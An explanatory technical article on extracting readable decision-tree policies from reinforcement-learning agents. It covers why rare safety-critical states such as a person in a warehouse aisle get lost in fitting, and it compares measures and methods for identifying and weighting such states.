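# Weighting rare high-stakes states when extracting interpretable policies from agents

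## How a readable policy is extracted and why rare states drop out of it

Policy extraction is the practice of fitting a small, readable model to the recorded behaviour of a trained agent. The agent is usually a neural network that has learned by trial and error to steer a robot, play a game or run part of a power grid, and nobody can predict its next action by looking through its numerical weights. A decision tree with thirty nodes is a different matter: an engineer can read it in a few minutes, and a program can prove things about it. The trained agent is the teacher and the small model the student. (Papers also call the teacher an oracle or expert, and the student a surrogate.)

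The student is trained on records of what the teacher did, so each state appears in the data as often as the teacher encounters it in ordinary operation. A state where a wrong action could kill someone may supply only two records, while a routine state supplies ten thousand. How accurately the student reproduces the teacher's behavior in such rare states depends heavily on which states the training data includes and how much weight each one gets.

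### States, actions and returns

These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. At each moment the agent is in some state, which for a warehouse vehicle consists of its speed, its load and the distances its sensors report. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns an action to every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is its total reward.

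How good an action is depends on what comes after it, and two quantities express this. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define them for step t of an episode as

$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = Q_t^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))$$

$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')$$

where R(s) is the reward in state s, P(s,a,s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and V is zero once the episode has ended. The value V is the return to expect from s onwards if the agent follows π. The Q-value changes one thing: the agent takes action a now, whatever π would have picked, and follows π afterwards. In an empty aisle the Q-values of driving on and of braking are close together, since a needless stop costs a few seconds. With a person two metres ahead they are far apart.

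The last basic notion is the state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts. It builds up step by step from the starting state:

$$d_t^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s',\pi(s'),s)\,d_{t-1}^{\pi}(s')$$

and averaging over all the steps of an episode gives the overall distribution. The policy appears inside the sum, so two policies in the same building meet different states. A cautious vehicle and a reckless one would leave behind quite different records.

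### Recording the teacher and growing a tree

The basic procedure is to run the teacher, store each state with the action the teacher took in it, and fit the student to these pairs. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use it almost unchanged for video games. They run the teacher for 1,000 episodes per game, keep every state it visits, and fit a decision tree or a regression to the full set. They avoid hand-picked states so that the student reflects what the agent does. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, collected 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes of simulated drones that share a 20-by-20 grid. Among more elaborate methods, VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, repeats the basic procedure and favours states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward according to the teacher's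 Q-values.

A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question at each node, typically whether some feature of the state lies below a threshold, and ends in leaves that each carry an action. The usual way to grow one is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). As scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, describes it, the algorithm tries candidate features and thresholds at a node, and for each candidate it computes

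$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n}\,H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}\,H_{\text{right}}, \qquad H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

Here n is the number of records at the node, and p<sub>k</sub> is the share of records in a group on which the teacher took action k. H is the Gini impurity, which is zero when all the records in a group carry the same action. CART keeps the split with the lowest G, then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. When it stops, each leaf takes the majority action of its records. The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split for its immediate gain and never revises earlier ones. Frequency affects the choice of split through the fractions in front of the two impurities, which give each group of records influence in proportion to its size.

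The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)]$$

with $\hat\pi$ the student and D a set of states, usually held back from the fit. A fidelity figure means little without D. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% on 20,000 held-out pairs, an average over the situations their drones typically meet. As a guarantee this is worth nothing: the worst-case bound they derive from it, over an episode of 200 steps, lets the probability of a collision rise to 4.2, when certainty is 1.

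### A vehicle, a hundred people and a student that never brakes

Suppose we record 100,000 states from a warehouse vehicle. In 99,900 of them the aisle is clear and the teacher drives on. In the other 100 a person is in the path. The teacher brakes in 98 of these and drives on in the other 2, where the person is crouching. The following comparison shows how three possible students would do.

| Student | Records matched | Fidelity |
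|---|---|---|
| Always drives on | 99,902 | 99.902% |
| Brakes for every person | 99,998 | 99.998% |
| Brakes for a person unless the person is crouching | 100,000 | 100% |

The first student has a fidelity of 99.902%, even though it would run over anyone who stepped into the aisle. Its failure to brake for the two crouching people counts as agreement, because the teacher makes the same mistake. Its fidelity is within 0.1 percentage points of that of a student that brakes for everybody.

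CART does not necessarily produce the first student. If one of the recorded features is a flag for "person in the path", an unrestricted tree splits on it at once, because the split reduces the impurity of the whole set from about 0.00196 to about 0.00004 and no other single split in this data does much better. The rare states disappear when something else in the fit works against that split, and in practice several things do.

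The first reason rare states drop out is their small share of the loss. Real teachers do more than drive on and brake. Suppose the records also distinguish two speeds in clear aisles, and a question about the load would correct 500 speed errors, while the person flag would correct 96 errors. The speed rule then reduces the loss about five times as much as the rule that keeps people alive, so the fit selects it wherever the two compete.

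The records may also have no flag for a person. Suppose the sensors show a person only as an object that is both close and warm, and 10,000 records contain a close object, nearly always a shelf. Splitting on closeness alone lowers the impurity by about 0.000017, roughly a hundredth of what the flag would achieve. The large gain comes only when the tree then splits on warmth, and a greedy search doesn't look ahead to that second split when it scores the first.

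The effect of a minimum leaf size is easier to see. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a minimum of five records per leaf, to keep the tree from fitting noise, and the library also allows the minimum to be a percentage of the data. At 0.5%, every leaf in the warehouse tree needs 500 records. The 100 states with a person in them then share a leaf with at least 400 ordinary states, where the majority action is to drive on, so the tree loses its braking rule. A minimum of five records keeps that rule but prevents a separate leaf for the two crouching people, so the tree brakes for everyone.

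Pruning cuts a grown tree back. Cost-complexity pruning, the method that belongs with CART, minimises

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\tilde T|$$

where R(T) is the error rate of tree T, $|\tilde T|$ is its number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. In the warehouse, a leaf for crouching people removes 2 errors in 100,000, so it survives only while α stays below 0.00002. The leaf for people in general removes another 96 and survives up to 0.00096. Above that price the tree shrinks to a single leaf that always drives on. Between the two prices lies a wide range in which the pruned tree looks safe and reports nothing of the teacher's fault.

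Other pruning methods use a separate sample of records to choose which branches to keep. According to *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011), Ross Quinlan noticed in 1987 that such a method may remove the parts of a tree that handle rarer special cases because the pruning sample contains none of them. A sample of 1,000 records from the warehouse data has about a 37% chance of containing no person. Pruning by use has the same weakness. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove the nodes that the running policy visits least. They found that some seldom-visited nodes are crucial for reward, so they rerun the policy after each cut and reject the cut if the return falls too far, but this protects a rare state only if it comes up during the rerun.

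Finally, readability limits the size of the tree. The drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal reach 91.2% fidelity at depth 10 and 97.9% at depth 15, but each depth-15 tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, too many to read from end to end. (For auditing, they extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.) The smaller the tree, the more of its leaves go to frequent states. Searching for the best possible tree, instead of building one greedily as CART does, does not solve this. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) points out that trees built to maximise plain accuracy do poorly on the minority class of unbalanced data, since predicting the majority everywhere already scores well.

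### Are the trees to blame?

In *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) show that decision trees grown until every leaf is pure can be biased towards rare cases. They cite simulations in which such trees predicted over 10% more rare cases than the data contained. This disputes the common view in machine learning, repeated in a scikit-learn warning to users, that growing a tree biases it against rare cases. They argue that much of the reported neglect comes from the cut-off of 0.5 that turns a probability into a yes or no. In one of their examples, the event's probability averages about 0.22% and never exceeds 6% in a million observations, so even a perfect model with a cut-off of 0.5 would predict "no event" for all of them.

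This correction is useful but not very reassuring for policy extraction. When there are two actions, taking the majority action in a leaf amounts to the same cut-off. Phelps and colleagues also recommend pruning and a maximum depth, among other measures, to avoid predicting rare cases too often. A readable tree needs both anyway, so the students that people can read are also the ones most prone to losing rare cases.

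A pure tree does not necessarily get the rare cases right either. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) found a higher error rate for minority-class examples than for majority-class examples in all 26 datasets it examined. The two findings are compatible, because a tree can predict braking about as often as the teacher brakes and still do so in the wrong states. Leaves that cover few records are error-prone in general. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) reports that pruning was not an effective remedy when classes are unbalanced, but that a more balanced training set made errors less concentrated in the small leaves.

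The standard advice is therefore to balance the classes, so that all the records of one action together weigh as much as all the records of another. In the warehouse, each braking record would then count about 1,019 times as much as a driving record, which would protect the braking rule from most of the ways it could be lost. But balancing assigns weight by action, even though it is a kind of state that needs protection. If the vehicle also braked 20,000 times a day at loading docks, braking would be a common action, and balancing would add almost no weight to the records of people in the aisle. The two crouching records gain no weight even without the loading-dock braking, because they are labelled "drive on".

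### Two reasons for a state to be rare

The 100 person states are rare because people seldom walk into the warehouse aisle. A state can also be rare because of how the teacher drives. For example, there may be no records of the vehicle at full speed with a person one metre ahead, because the teacher brakes long before it gets there.

A state that the teacher avoids becomes a problem once the student is in control. Suppose the student brakes slightly late and enters a state that is missing from the training data. It acts more or less arbitrarily there and gets into worse trouble. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, explains that the data cover the demonstrated states but not those that arise from the student's own errors, so a low imitation error does not guarantee success. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on robots that work among people, names several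 remedies. One, known as DAgger, lets the student act while the expert labels the states it reaches. Another disturbs the expert with noise during its demonstrations, which forces it to show how it recovers.

None of this makes people enter the aisle more often. If they are there in one state out of a thousand, the student meets them at the same rate, and a thousand more hours of student driving mostly yields more empty aisle. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem in road traffic, where the little information about dangerous events is buried under normal data. It estimates that the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks is often more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. The warehouse, at 999 to 1, is at the edge of that range. It helps to look for rare events, stage them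 or simulate them, and to define them broadly enough that some exist. The University of Michigan's *self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite av algorithm training* (2026) reports that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, and that training on both together worked much better than training on crashes alone.

Staging does not replace the other remedy either. If ten thousand actors stepped in front of the teacher, it would brake in good time for nearly all of them, and the late-braking states would stay as empty as before. Extra weight cannot replace staging or the other remedy, because it only multiplies existing records. It could make the 98 braking records count enough to affect the extracted policy, but it can do nothing for a state with no records.

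The two kinds of rarity can also reinforce each other. Liu and Feng note that a safer vehicle meets fewer safety-critical events, so each improvement removes some of the data needed for the next. They also show that rare events make a neural network's learning signal much noisier, under the simplifying assumption that ordinary data contribute nothing to it. If this also holds for the teacher, its behaviour is least reliable in the states where the student has the fewest records of it.

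### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

Whether the student should brake for the two crouching people depends on its purpose. If it will replace the teacher and drive the vehicle, it should brake, and a good fit should smooth away the teacher's two errors as noise. If it is meant to explain the teacher to someone deciding whether the vehicle may keep running, it should drive on, because the teacher does. A student that brakes for every person is the better driver, but an accident investigator who used it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the teacher brakes for those two people.

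An extracted tree can also have faults that the original network lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and both achieved a perfect score. A verification program then found a case in which the tree could lose: if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network did not have this fault. The discovery was useful for anyone who wanted to replace the network with the tree, and adding one node at the top of the tree fixed the fault. But someone using the tree to describe the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

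In a larger example, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to switch connections in a small simulated power grid and fitted a tree of 100 leaves to its actions. They warn that an extracted policy can agree with the original overall and still fail in rare safety-critical cases, so they collected data for the tree only from states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit. The tree kept the grid running for the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the network. One reason they give is that calm states no longer dominated the fit. Another is that the network was only partly trained and still chose at random among similar actions, while the tree always chooses the same action in a given state.

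The tree is a clear success as a replacement for the network, apart from a brief overload of more than 20% in one episode, but it is much weaker as an explanation. It matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of the test states, and it relied on different information. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree's depended mainly on which element was connected where. The tree would therefore mislead an operator who used it to learn what the network bases its choices on.

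Papers on extraction do not always specify whether the extracted policy is meant to replace the agent or explain it, and the measures for these two goals can rank policies differently. In the spacecraft-landing game LunarLander, Qian and colleagues fitted two students to the same teacher. The tree agreed with the teacher in 78% of states and earned under half of the teacher's return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned nearly twice the teacher's return. They treat return as the primary measure and fidelity as secondary, which is reasonable for a replacement, but an explanation should put fidelity first. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing extraction methods generally aim at reward and so drift from the goal of explaining the agent. This objection is strongest when the student is too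 small to match the teacher everywhere, as a readable tree usually is.

Fidelity has the reverse limitation, since it measures agreement with a model rather than success at the task. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found simple models that closely imitated a network but predicted worse than an equally simple model fitted directly to the data. Engineers therefore have to decide what the extracted policy is for before they change any records. If it will replace the agent, they may relabel the two crouching records as "brake". If it is meant to explain the agent, those records have to stay as they are, and the student needs a leaf small enough to isolate them.

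## Deciding which states are high-stakes

Before anyone can protect or relabel the two crouching records, they have to find them among 100,000 others. This requires a program that scores each state, giving high scores to states where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. Papers usually call such states critical. This definition doesn't specify which actions to compare, and the published measures differ mainly in which ones they use.

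### Five measures on four states

Suppose the warehouse vehicle can drive on, brake or steer to either side, and has these Q-values in four states:

| State | Drive on | Brake | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 100 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Person ahead, shelves on both sides | −110 | 90 | −30 | −30 |
| People ahead and on the right, free lane on the left | −110 | 90 | 90 | −110 |
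| Open edge of a loading dock on the right | 90 | 90 | 90 | −130 |

The simplest measure is the Q-gap between the best and the worst action:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects scenes of an agent's behaviour to show to people, ranks states by the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains. VIPER uses the same gap as a training weight. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which studies one agent advising another, calls this measure pessimistic because it measures the loss if the learner takes the worst action.

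Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. The result is the expected loss from acting at random once:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the Q-values across actions. Their reasoning starts from the return G, which varies partly because the action varies and partly by chance afterwards. Subtracting the variance that remains once the action is fixed leaves the part that depends on the action:

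$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s,a)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

They give every action the same probability here, including actions the agent would never take. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, which is the smallest loss in expected return that a mistake could cause.

The last measure needs no Q-values, only a policy that chooses partly at random. It is the entropy of the action probabilities:

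$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Low entropy means the policy strongly favours a few actions, and Huang and colleagues count a state as critical when the entropy falls below a threshold. For example, suppose the vehicle picks each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>Q/10</sup>.

| State | Highest − lowest | Highest − mean | Variance | Highest − second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
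| Clear aisle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.378 |
| Person between shelves | 200 | 110 | 5,100 | **120** | **0.000** |
| Two people, one free lane | 200 | 100 | **10,000** | 0 | 0.693 |
| Dock edge | **220** | 55 | 9,075 | 0 | 1.099 |

Highest minus mean also ranks the person between shelves first. Both that measure and low entropy rank states highly when only one action works. Highest minus lowest ranks the dock edge first, because a single disastrous action is enough to widen the gap. Variance is largest when the actions split evenly into good and bad. The gap between the highest and second-highest values gives the strangest ranking, placing the clear aisle above two states where a wrong move is disastrous. Two equally good actions bring this gap to zero, however bad the rest are.

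For policy extraction, the highest-minus-lowest gap is the best place to start because it never gives a low score to a state with a disastrous action. However, it overstates some risks. A small tree that loses a rule will usually fall back on the routine action, which at the dock edge is to drive on, and that is safe. Once a first student exists, an engineer can instead compare the Q-value of the teacher's action with that of the student's action. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a similar option, in which the advising agent uses the learner's action as the baseline instead of the worst one. In the warehouse, this gap would be 200 for both states with people and zero for the dock edge and the clear aisle. Its drawback is that it changes whenever the student does.

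All the Q-value measures treat a missed reward like a harm. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in Pac-Man the important states included those directly next to food, where moving away forfeits a large reward. The measures also leave out states that look dramatic but where the agent's next action won't change the outcome. Karino and colleagues show a frame from Breakout that doesn't count as critical because the paddle will return the ball whatever the agent does next.

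A Q-gap is also limited because it describes a single departure from the policy, after which the agent returns to the policy. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) argues for this reason that such a gap does not measure the difference in value between two policies. If a student drives slightly too fast at every step, the gap at each step can be small even though the repeated mistakes together lead to a collision.

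Deciding which states are high-stakes also requires a threshold. Karino and colleagues count the top 10% of states as critical, and when there are too many states to score, they set the cut-off from the 1,000 most recently visited. A quota like this labels some states critical even in an environment that has none. In the warehouse data it would select 10,000 records, of which at most 100 contain a person. A threshold in units of reward, such as a gap of 50, avoids this problem if people can judge what those units mean.

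### When low entropy says little about stakes

Huang and colleagues tried both entropy and Q-values on simulated highway driving and found the Q-values more reliable. They had trained their policies by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much return. In principle, such a policy has low entropy only where the choice of action matters a lot. But a policy can also learn to exploit the environment to raise its entropy without really varying its behavior, as in their example of action clipping. Suppose the simulator cuts every steering command above 1 down to 1. In a state that demands a hard turn, the policy can then scatter its commands between 1 and 5 and still turn the wheel to the same position every time. Its entropy would be high, so the state would look unimportant.

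Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite problem. Acting at random never increases the expected return, so training tends towards a nearly deterministic policy, which has low entropy everywhere. In the warehouse example, if the vehicle chooses with probabilities proportional to e<sup>Q</sup> instead of e<sup>Q/10</sup>, the entropy of the clear aisle drops from 1.378 to 0.672, slightly below the 0.693 of the state with two people. The aisle now ranks as more critical than that state, although nothing about the aisle has changed. A fully deterministic teacher has zero entropy in every state, so entropy cannot be used to rank them.

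Entropy therefore suits teachers that were trained to stay random where randomness does no harm. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values.

### Without a trustworthy value function

Many teachers come without Q-values, and even when Q-values are available, the ones that matter here can be wrong. The lowest Q-value in a state often rests on little experience, because it belongs to an action the teacher has learned to avoid. A teacher can play very well with poor estimates of its bad actions, as long as it ranks the best action first. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a large gap between the best action and the alternative makes confusing them less likely. This is a reason to trust the teacher's choice of action, but not its estimate of the gap's size.

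If the teacher has learned only the value V of each state, an engineer can compute the Q-values by simulating one step per action. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* did this for Pac-Man, averaging the value of the next state over the ghosts' random moves.

If the teacher provides only action probabilities, the difference between the highest and lowest log probability is an easily computed substitute. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses it for two of its four agents. The logarithm matters because, for a policy proportional to e<sup>Q/10</sup>, it makes the gap exactly the highest-minus-lowest Q-gap divided by 10, so the four warehouse states score 0.3, 20, 20 and 22. With raw probabilities, the dock edge would score only 0.33, against 1.0 for the person between shelves. This relationship to the Q-gap isn't guaranteed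 for other kinds of policy. One agent trained on Pong in the paper won by nearly the maximum score, yet its network appeared to underestimate the importance of a whole range of situations.

The most direct approach is to try the actions out. An engineer returns a simulator to the state in question, forces one action, lets the teacher finish the episode, and repeats this for every action. Grushin and colleagues use a variant in which the agent takes n random actions in a row before its policy resumes. They define the "true criticality" of the moment as the expected loss of return:

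$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here R is the discounted return from step t on, and π′ is the policy with the n random actions. For n = 1, this equals the highest-minus-mean gap if the agent's own action is the best one. Larger values of n measure how much return repeated mistakes lose. In the shooting game Beamrider, one random action seldom did much damage, but sixteen usually did. A student that has lost a rule keeps repeating its mistake, so larger values of n are closer to its situation.

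The cost of branching on each action is the number of states times the number of actions, the number of rollouts per action and the length of each rollout. Grushin and colleagues keep the length down by cutting a rollout off after h steps, which loses an expected fraction γ<sup>h</sup> of the effect, where γ is the discount factor. For a loss of 1% at γ = 0.99, h is 459. With 20 rollouts for each of four actions, the warehouse data would require

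$$100{,}000 \times 4 \times 20 \times 459 \approx 3.7 \text{ billion steps}$$

A simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second would need more than four days. Twenty rollouts are also too few to detect unlikely accidents reliably. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 rollouts end safely. A 95% chance of seeing at least one crash requires about 300 rollouts, or fifteen times as much computation.

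The 20-rollout version takes about two hours for 2,000 states. Shortlisting states with a quicker measure and branching only from those would reduce this time. Grushin and colleagues provide some evidence of how much such a shortlist would catch. They matched a quick measure to true criticality and derived a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a set tolerance. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses. That is much better than chance, but it misses more than half of the losses. When collecting calibration data, they sampled some moments evenly across the quick measure and others as they naturally occur, to catch moments that score low but are highly critical. Some rollouts should go to low-scoring states for the same reason.

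All of this requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, or one deterministic enough to reach the same state again by replaying every action from the start. Grushin and colleagues state that their method cannot estimate true criticality if neither is possible.

When actions are continuous, it is impossible to compare the Q-values of all of them. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 values and compared the Q-values of those. With six joints to control, the same grid would have 200<sup>6</sup>, or 64 trillion, combinations, so Karino and colleagues estimated the variance for a simulated walking robot from 1,000 randomly sampled actions. Random sampling still gives absurd actions as much weight as sensible ones. On a motorway, almost any moment is high-stakes if the comparison includes turning the wheel as far as it goes. It therefore makes sense to restrict the comparison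 to actions the student could plausibly produce, such as those in the leaves of a first tree.

### Pivotal steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing searches, commands or messages. It usually has no Q-function, and it has too many possible actions to list. Recent work therefore measures stakes by having the agent choose again from the same state. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2025) studies agents that answer questions by searching the web. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent redraws its action there and then continues with its most probable choices. Among 294 states from 70 tasks, redrawing made almost no difference in more than half, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. If the reward is either 1 or 0, a standard deviation that high means at least a fifth of the redraws earn 1 and at least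 a fifth earn 0.

Because redrawing takes a lot of compute, they use entropy as a shortcut, but they treat high entropy as the sign of a critical state, whereas Huang and colleagues use low entropy. The two findings are compatible because maximum-entropy training leaves an agent random where the choice is harmless, while a language model spreads its probabilities when several next steps look plausible. In these search tasks, that tended to happen when the outcome was still open. An engineer who borrows the entropy measure has to check whether high or low entropy marks critical states for the teacher at hand.

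A more serious problem for policy extraction is that redrawing compares only actions the agent is likely to take. If a teacher always brakes for a person, that state scores zero. This is reasonable when the aim is to train the teacher further, since it has nothing left to learn there, but the student must keep that reliable braking. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the final answer, partly addresses this by counting only redrawn sentences that differ in meaning from the original. The replacements still come from the model itself, so the method cannot measure the effect of an alternative that the model never produces.

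Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, look for the step where a coding agent's run goes wrong. They restart the agent many times from intermediate steps of a failed run and estimate the probability of success from each. They treat a step as decisive if this probability drops sharply after it. Decisive steps often came early and looked harmless. In one run, a file search turned the agent towards the wrong part of the program, and successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32.

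Four strong language models read the same 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake. At about two thirds of the steps they marked, the probability of success did not fall, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. This casts doubt on the easiest method, which is to ask a model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a supervisor model judge, yes or no, whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the outcome. Judging the next action differs from finding a mistake in a finished run, so these results are only indirect evidence against the supervisor. Checking it against restarts on a sample of steps would still be wise.

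The restarts are also limited by the computation they need, an average of 331 continuations per failed run. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually over many steps, and in simulated repetitions even the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The point of no return, after which success is very unlikely, was easier to identify. When the chance of success declines gradually, it is better to mark a range of steps as high-stakes than a single step.

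Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the cost by replaying only some decisions. From a restored state, the same agent finishes the task once after the action it chose and once after a feasible alternative, and D is the difference between the two final scores. A predictor supplies a guess d for every decision, and each decision has a known probability q of being replayed. The estimate is

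$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where S is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if it did not. On average this corrects the predictor's errors, but single estimates can be wild. With d = 0.2, q = 0.1 and a replay in which only the chosen action succeeded, the estimate is 8.2, although the true difference cannot exceed 1. The method suits averages over a kind of state much better than a ranking of individual states.

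All these measures concern success at the task, but an agent can fix a bug and also delete a customer's files along the way. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) focuses on irreversibility instead, arguing that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. Engineers can apply this without any restarts by listing the tools that delete, pay or send, and marking every state in which the agent can call one.

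### Harms missing from the reward

The warehouse Q-values above include a heavy penalty for hitting someone. Suppose the designers had rewarded deliveries and penalized lost time, but forgotten that penalty. With a person ahead, driving on would then be worth 100 and braking 98, just as in the clear aisle. The gap between the two actions would fall from 200 to 2 in the state where the harm occurs. Variance would shrink too, and rollouts would not help if they added up the same reward. An engineer who ranked states by any of these measures would put this state near the bottom of the list.

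The two crouching people illustrate a different fault. Here the reward includes the penalty, but the teacher presumably fails to recognise the people, so its Q-values resemble those of an empty aisle. Rollouts can correct these estimates, because a simulated collision subtracts 110 points whether or not the teacher expected it. They can't correct for anything the reward omits, so the decision to run them should take into account which fault is more likely.

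This matters most when the student is meant as an explanation. The teacher's estimate of the stakes is useful information about the teacher, so Huang and colleagues show people an agent's critical states. If a car's critical states don't include red lights, something is wrong with the car. But using the same estimate to choose the training data builds the teacher's blind spots into the student, and the person reading the tree has no way to notice. Whoever selects the states needs a standard from outside the agent, much as *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) judges a robot by the human's reward function rather than the robot's own.

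A cost critic is one such standard. It is a second value function, trained on a record of harm instead of the reward:

$$Q^{C}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} c_k \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big]$$

with c<sub>k</sub> the cost at step k, for instance 1 for touching a person and 0 otherwise. The stakes of a state are then the difference between the highest and the lowest Q<sup>C</sup>. If driving on leads to contact with probability 0.9 and braking with probability 0.05, the cost gap between the two actions is 0.85, even if the reward ignores people altogether. An engineer can fit a cost critic to an existing teacher without retraining it, provided that somebody has recorded the harm and that enough examples exist to learn from. The second condition is hard to meet for exactly the rare events at issue, and near misses can help.

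Meng and colleagues provide an example for language-model agents. They set separate limits on two costs, one for making unsupported claims and one for trying to open data reserved for the evaluator. They predict each cost from the history so far. The predictors score the situation as a whole, so measuring a gap between actions would require predictors that also take the action as input.

Experts can also name the states directly. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes criticality as a number from 0 to 1 and compares the setting to a driving lesson, in which a teacher knows which moments are critical. For policy extraction, a rule such as "a person within three metres and a speed above one metre per second" is more practical than a score for each state. Dmitruka and Freivalds used such a rule for their power grid, with a cut-off of 85%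 line load. These rules take little work to write and anyone can dispute them, which is an advantage in a safety review. But they cover only situations that somebody thought of, and the data must contain the features they refer to. For example, a rule about a crouching person is useless if the sensors cannot tell a person from a box.

### Critical, dangerous and unsafe states

With a model of the environment, a program can compute the classes of states that an expert would otherwise have to name. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from such a model and a safety property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent never collides". For each state they compute the lowest probability of violating the property within h steps that any policy can achieve. The risk of an action is the average of this probability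 over the states it may lead to:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\;\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

An action is safe if its risk is at most a threshold ε, which the user sets. This gives four classes of states:

- **Safe:** every action is safe.
- **Critical:** some actions are safe and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** no action is safe, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the violation has happened.

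The three warehouse states with a person or a dock edge would all be critical for a suitable ε. A state in which a vehicle is at full speed with a person one metre ahead would be dangerous, but the choice of action may make little difference there. The Q-gap can therefore be small, and a ranking by stakes can leave the state out, even though someone investigating an accident would want it in the data.

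Rieder and colleagues use these classes to build a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. In dangerous states it allows only the least risky action. Since a shield is a huge table, they explain it with a hierarchy of trees. The top tree assigns a state to one of the four classes. A second tree covers the states in one leaf of the first and shows which actions the shield permits there. A third shows what could follow from a forbidden action. In their introductory example, an agent at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second permits only braking because the distance is below 5. The third tree shows that keeping the current speed brings the agent to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

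The saving in size can be large. For a simulated three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree representing it had 555 nodes. In the hierarchy, the top tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45. In the simplest highway, the single tree and the top tree both had 7 nodes, so using a hierarchy made little difference.

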